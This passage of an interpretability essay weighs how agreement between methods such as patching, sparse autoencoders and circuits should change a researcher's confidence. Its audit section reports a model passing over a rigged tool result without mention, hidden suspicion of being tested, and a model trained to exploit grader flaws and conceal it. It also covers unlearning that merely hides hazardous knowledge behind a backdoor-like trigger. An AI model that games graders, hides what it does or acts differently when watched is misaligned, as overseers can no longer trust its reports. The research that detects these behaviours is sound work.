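Circuit analysis also has a gap between reading and control. Patching can locate the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact, so editing the weights in those layers seems a natural way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each fact, they damaged the model's representation of the subject, restored the original activation at one layer and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited MLP weights at different layers to replace the fact with a false one.

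The layers that patching identified did not predict which layers would be best to edit. The choice of layer alone predicted an edit's success far better than the patching results for the edited fact did.

Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer played no part in recalling the fact. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 each add one unit of "Paris" to the activation for "Eiffel Tower", and an attention head reads the total at layer 20. Patching would correctly identify layers 5 to 7 as the source of "Paris". But an edit at layer 15 could subtract three units of "Paris" and add three of "Rome", and the head would then copy "Rome" because it reads the total after the edit. The edit's success would not show that layer 15 stored the fact or that patching was wrong.

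More recent work suggests that facts are also less concentrated than researchers assume when they search for a single best layer. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still interpret them. A patching experiment can therefore find a real path even though editing that path doesn't change the answer, because the other paths still produce it.

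Editing can also appear to remove knowledge that is still in the model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods whose effects generalized seemed to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behavior when the input contains a trigger. These models score lower on questions about the hazardous material, so the training does control their answers, but checking whether the facts are gone also requires looking inside the model.

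## How agreement or conflict should change confidence

Scientists in other fields have long used agreement between methods as evidence, and philosophers have debated when that agreement should be trusted. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods each. Two different tests of anxiety should give similar results, and they should agree with each other more than an anxiety questionnaire agrees with a sociability questionnaire. If all questionnaires correlate with one another, the scores may depend more on the format than on the trait. By the same reasoning, a refusal direction should match a refusal circuit better than a politeness circuit.

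In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt gave an argument for trusting results on which several methods agree. If n methods each go wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, they all go wrong together with probability pⁿ. For three methods that are each wrong 30% of the time, that is 0.3³, or 2.7%. (The probability that the conclusion is false also depends on how plausible it was beforehand.) But if a shared flaw makes all three methods go wrong together 20% of the time, adding more methods with the same flaw cannot bring the probability that they all go wrong below 20%.

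Jacob Stegenga objected in 2009 that scientists seldom have the agreement between methods that such arguments assume. Different methods often give results that conflict or that nobody knows how to compare, and these arguments offer no rule for combining them. Interpretability has this problem too, since there is no common scale for a cosine similarity, a share of overlapping connections and a change in the refusal rate.

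Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong requirement. On his account, a new method adds support when it should give the same result if the favored explanation is right and a different result if a particular rival is right. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, then tried other kinds of pollen and finally powdered minerals. These experiments used the same liquid and much the same equipment, so many possible errors would have affected all of them. But the other pollen still ruled out the idea that the motion came from the unusual shape of the first grains, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter.

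The same logic can count against a finding. Early electron microscopes showed bag-like structures in bacteria, called mesosomes, but these did not appear consistently when scientists prepared the samples in other ways. This inconsistency showed that the preparation had created them. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account when applied to agreement between theoretical models. But comparing a circuit with a direction is closer to Brown's case, because the circuit and the direction both come from experiments on the same network.

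### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives a direction a 50% chance of being a feature the model uses, then checks it against a second method. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. If the feature is real, the methods agree 80% of the time, and if it isn't, they agree 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

belief after agreement = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%

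belief after conflict = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 22%

Two methods are more likely to agree on a feature that isn't real if they share flaws, and more likely to disagree about a real one if either method gives different results from run to run.

| Situation | Agreement if the feature is real | Agreement if it is not | Belief after agreement | Belief after conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
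| Few shared flaws | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Shared flaws | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Unstable methods | 50% | 30% | 63% | 42% |

Shared flaws mainly weaken the case for trusting agreement, while instability mainly weakens the case for worrying about conflict.

The example also shows why the choice of the next test matters. Suppose the 60% in the second row has a specific cause. In half of the cases without a real feature, a quirk in the contrast data makes the methods agree 90% of the time, and in the other half they agree 30% of the time. After one agreement, belief stands at 57%. If a third method uses the same contrast data and agrees as well, belief rises only to 59%, because the quirk predicts that result even better than a real feature does. Now suppose the third method uses new data, on which the quirk would produce agreement only 10% of the time. If it agrees, belief rises to 88%.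 (Both figures assume that the two results are independent once we know which explanation is right.)

### The flaws that these methods share

Probes, difference-in-means vectors and SAEs usually use the same activations. If those activations have an odd property, such as abnormally large values on the first token of every text, it can affect all three methods.

The methods often share contrast data as well, so a confound in the data can distort the results of every method that uses it. For example, all of Kazei's refusals involved recent events. Sometimes one method supplies the data or selection rule for another, as when Yeo and colleagues kept only latents close to the refusal direction.

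The third shared flaw is the assumption of linearity. If a model represents a concept along a curve, a probe, a contrast and an SAE may all return similar straight-line approximations, and their agreement will hide the curve. Circuit searches do not require features to be directions, but attribution uses its own linear approximation.

Control experiments give some idea of how often methods would agree if there were nothing to find.

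### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description from sample passages, then used it to judge whether the right words were marked in other passages. Scores for the random copies were often close to those for the trained models, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test can produce low scores.

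A random network can pass because text is already structured. The network responds similarly each time it receives the word "vodka", so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. Latents from the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained models became less token-specific in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Their result suggests that a match on a single word is weak evidence of a learned feature. A match on something like refusal is harder to explain this way, because the requests that trigger it share no fixed vocabulary.

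In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language models intact and restricted the SAEs. They froze the latents' directions at random values, froze the encoder, or let the directions move only while their cosine with a random starting point stayed at 0.8 or higher. The restricted SAEs scored close to normal ones on readable latents (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

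The third kind of restriction is looser than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. A latent that started out unrelated to a real feature could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Even so, the results show an SAE can have readable latents and support successful edits without finding the model's own directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, even though all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The activations had only 100 dimensions, so unrelated features typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, five times the level in Gemma 2 2B, which makes them harder to separate. But the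 features the SAEs missed were mostly rare, and so are many behaviors that matter for safety.

### Running the same method twice

A conflict between two methods should change confidence less if two runs of one of them also disagree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. Only 30% of latents were shared in an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, and 42% were shared in a smaller one for Pythia-160M.

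Both figures are far above chance, so the SAEs are responding to something stable. But many of the latents that did not recur had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that a second SAE would learn the same latent. An older SAE design that penalizes total activation strength was more stable than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs of the older type found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

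A 2026 follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, makes the instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Most latents fell into two groups, a large stable one that reappeared in nearly every SAE and a smaller unstable one that reappeared in almost none. Removing stable latents damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Fragments of words were mentioned in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

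The unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, even though their individual directions changed. This could produce a false conflict. Suppose a refusal direction lies in a four-dimensional region, and one SAE splits the direction equally among four perpendicular latents. Its cosine with each latent would be only 0.5, although the four together contain all of it. Researchers should therefore compare the direction with groups of latents before deciding that the SAE missed it.

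However, such a comparison needs its own baseline. The unstable latents in GPT-2 spanned an effective 59–65% of the available dimensions, so a random vector would have roughly that share of its squared length in the same subspace. Finding that a direction lies mostly inside that subspace would therefore mean little.

### Many circuits for one behavior

Circuit analysis has a similar problem, because many different circuits can explain the same behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

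They also started with two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that carried out their steps, as alignment search does. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. In every case, swapping values between runs changed the output exactly as predicted, so that test could not show which algorithm the network used.

The median number of explanations that began from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so the network's behavior rules out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which may rule out many explanations, but nobody can list all of its circuits to check.

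Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits in language models do different things. The models had to copy a repeated sequence, continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were larger, which could suggest that the models process rare tokens separately.

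But circuits found for rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between common and rare tokens without disrupting the copying. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different parts of the model, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

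A difference between two circuits is weak evidence that a model has two mechanisms. A better test is to run each circuit on the other's inputs. In that test, researchers have to keep only the connections that the search selected. When Makou and colleagues kept every connection leaving a selected part, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, which made poor circuits look good.

How much agreement or conflict should change confidence also depends on the circuit's level of detail. Li and Subramani found that their neuron-level circuits, which barely overlapped between tasks, also varied between examples of the same task, while circuits of whole heads and MLPs stayed consistent. A direction may therefore match circuits of heads and MLPs too easily and neuron-level circuits too rarely.

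### When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

An earlier paper by Makelov and colleagues, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), describes how changing a direction can produce the expected change in behavior even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. This misleading result requires one direction that tracks a concept but has no effect on later layers, and a second, "dormant" direction that barely varies on normal inputs but would change the output if moved.

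Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (x, y). The first, x, is 1 when a sentence is about Paris and −1 when it is about Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second, y, is always 0 on real text, but the model would output "Paris" if it were 1. A probe along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) gives 0.71 for Paris and −0.71 for Rome, so it is always right.

Suppose a researcher patches v's value from the Paris sentence into the Rome sentence. This raises the reading by 1.41, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) and changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model then outputs "Paris". The value of v tracks the concept and patching it controls the output, yet neither coordinate carries the concept to the output in normal use.

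A researcher who knows what later layers read can check for the illusion by patching only that part of the activation. Here later layers read only y, which is 0 in both sentences, so patching it does nothing, which reveals the illusion. The activation from the original patch, (0, 1), would also look unusual, because no real sentence produces it.

According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that directions from alignment search are still useful because they let researchers predict and change what a model does. This is a fair defense of the method as a tool. But a monitor built on the direction v would fail if the model were retrained so that x no longer tracked the city, and the model's answers would not reveal the failure.

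### Cross-checking in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example of cross-checking because the method under test, natural language autoencoders, was known to produce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its descriptions of activations often got specific details wrong but were more reliable about general themes and about claims that recurred over several tokens.

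Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When one version replied in Russian, the descriptions had referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This discovery is the best corroboration in the audit. Training data do not depend on the activations or on any assumption about directions, so the discovery rules out the explanation that the describing model had made up the theme.

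In another case, the model had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had worked out in advance. Attribution graphs, which trace the influence of learned features on an output, supported this account by showing that the model attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its own. The descriptions also mentioned deception, though only at the token where the model gave its answer. The graphs did not test that claim, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

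Other checks gave mixed results. The descriptions indicated that the model, while writing a couplet, planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in a description to mouse-related ones, turned both versions back into activations, and steered with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the one from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6, although it consistently worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The failure in Opus is weak evidence against the plan because the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer.

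Claude's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested is harder to check because nobody can observe it directly, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. The descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it was being tested. They also mentioned a test in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, and steering the model toward or away from awareness of testing raised or lowered it as expected.

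Steering is a weaker check than rewriting prompts. It adds a vector for "this is a test" to the activations that the method then describes, so a description of a test could reflect the added vector. Rewriting prompts avoids that problem, but the descriptions might still reflect the style of exam questions rather than a belief about being tested. On a blackmail test, however, the model mentioned being evaluated more often than the descriptions did, and even descriptions of tokens next to those statements didn't mention it.

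The comparison with SAEs shows that agreement between methods does not guarantee that the details are correct. SAE features generally supported the descriptions, even though many specific claims in the descriptions were false. These features tend to represent broad concepts, so they can confirm that a text concerns Korean history but not that it names a particular king.

Conflict between the methods could also have misled the researchers. In a separate test, they used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the models that grade its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents using natural language autoencoders could discover the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Treating the missing SAE feature as evidence against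 the natural language descriptions would have made the researchers less confident in a correct finding.

### What each pattern should do to confidence

The table shows how each kind of agreement or conflict should change confidence in a direction and in a circuit, assuming the result beats a suitable baseline.

| Pattern | Confidence in the direction | Confidence in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Rises slightly if the methods share data, more if they do not | Rises if the circuit's parts write that direction |
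| Different directions | Falls as a complete account of the behavior | Changes little |
| Same parts | Rises if the search for parts did not use the direction | Rises on the same condition |
| Different parts | Falls if the circuit works without the parts that write or read the direction | Falls if the circuit fails on inputs where the other parts succeed |
| Same effect | Rises as a tool for control, less as an explanation | Rises slightly |
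| Different effects | Falls if the effect needs activations that real text never produces | Falls if removing the circuit leaves the behavior intact |
| Same predictions | Rises a lot if rival explanations predict something else | Rises a lot on the same condition |
| Different predictions | Falls if its prediction was wrong | Falls if its prediction was wrong |

Finding different directions should lower confidence only modestly, because directions can differ for many harmless reasons. Refusal vectors with low cosine similarity can act through the same connections, and the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the one the model writes. A researcher's choice of labels can also create a conflict, as it did in Othello when researchers labeled discs "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours".

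Agreement on the parts is more informative, but only when the two searches are separate. They were not separate for the attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir linked to misalignment. If the parts differ, the first step is to repeat the circuit search. If two runs of that search differ from each other as much as the original two searches did, the conflict gives almost no information about the direction.

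Methods are more likely to agree by accident on the effects of an intervention than on anything else. A random vector can stop a model from refusing, and a normally dormant direction can produce exactly the answer a researcher hoped for. Agreement on effects is stronger evidence if the methods also agree on side effects, with interventions no stronger than the activations real inputs produce. If an effect disappears at those strengths, confidence in the direction as an explanation should fall sharply, even if the direction remains useful for steering. A circuit whose removal changes nothing may still produce the behavior in the intact model, with a backup taking over when it is removed, so the researcher should block both before ruling the circuit out.

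When the two methods lead to conflicting predictions, running the model can show which one is right. Suppose a researcher predicts from the direction that the model will refuse a reworded harmful request, and from the circuit that it will answer. If the model answers, the researcher should trust the circuit more and the direction less for requests of that kind, and can then look for what else the direction was measuring.
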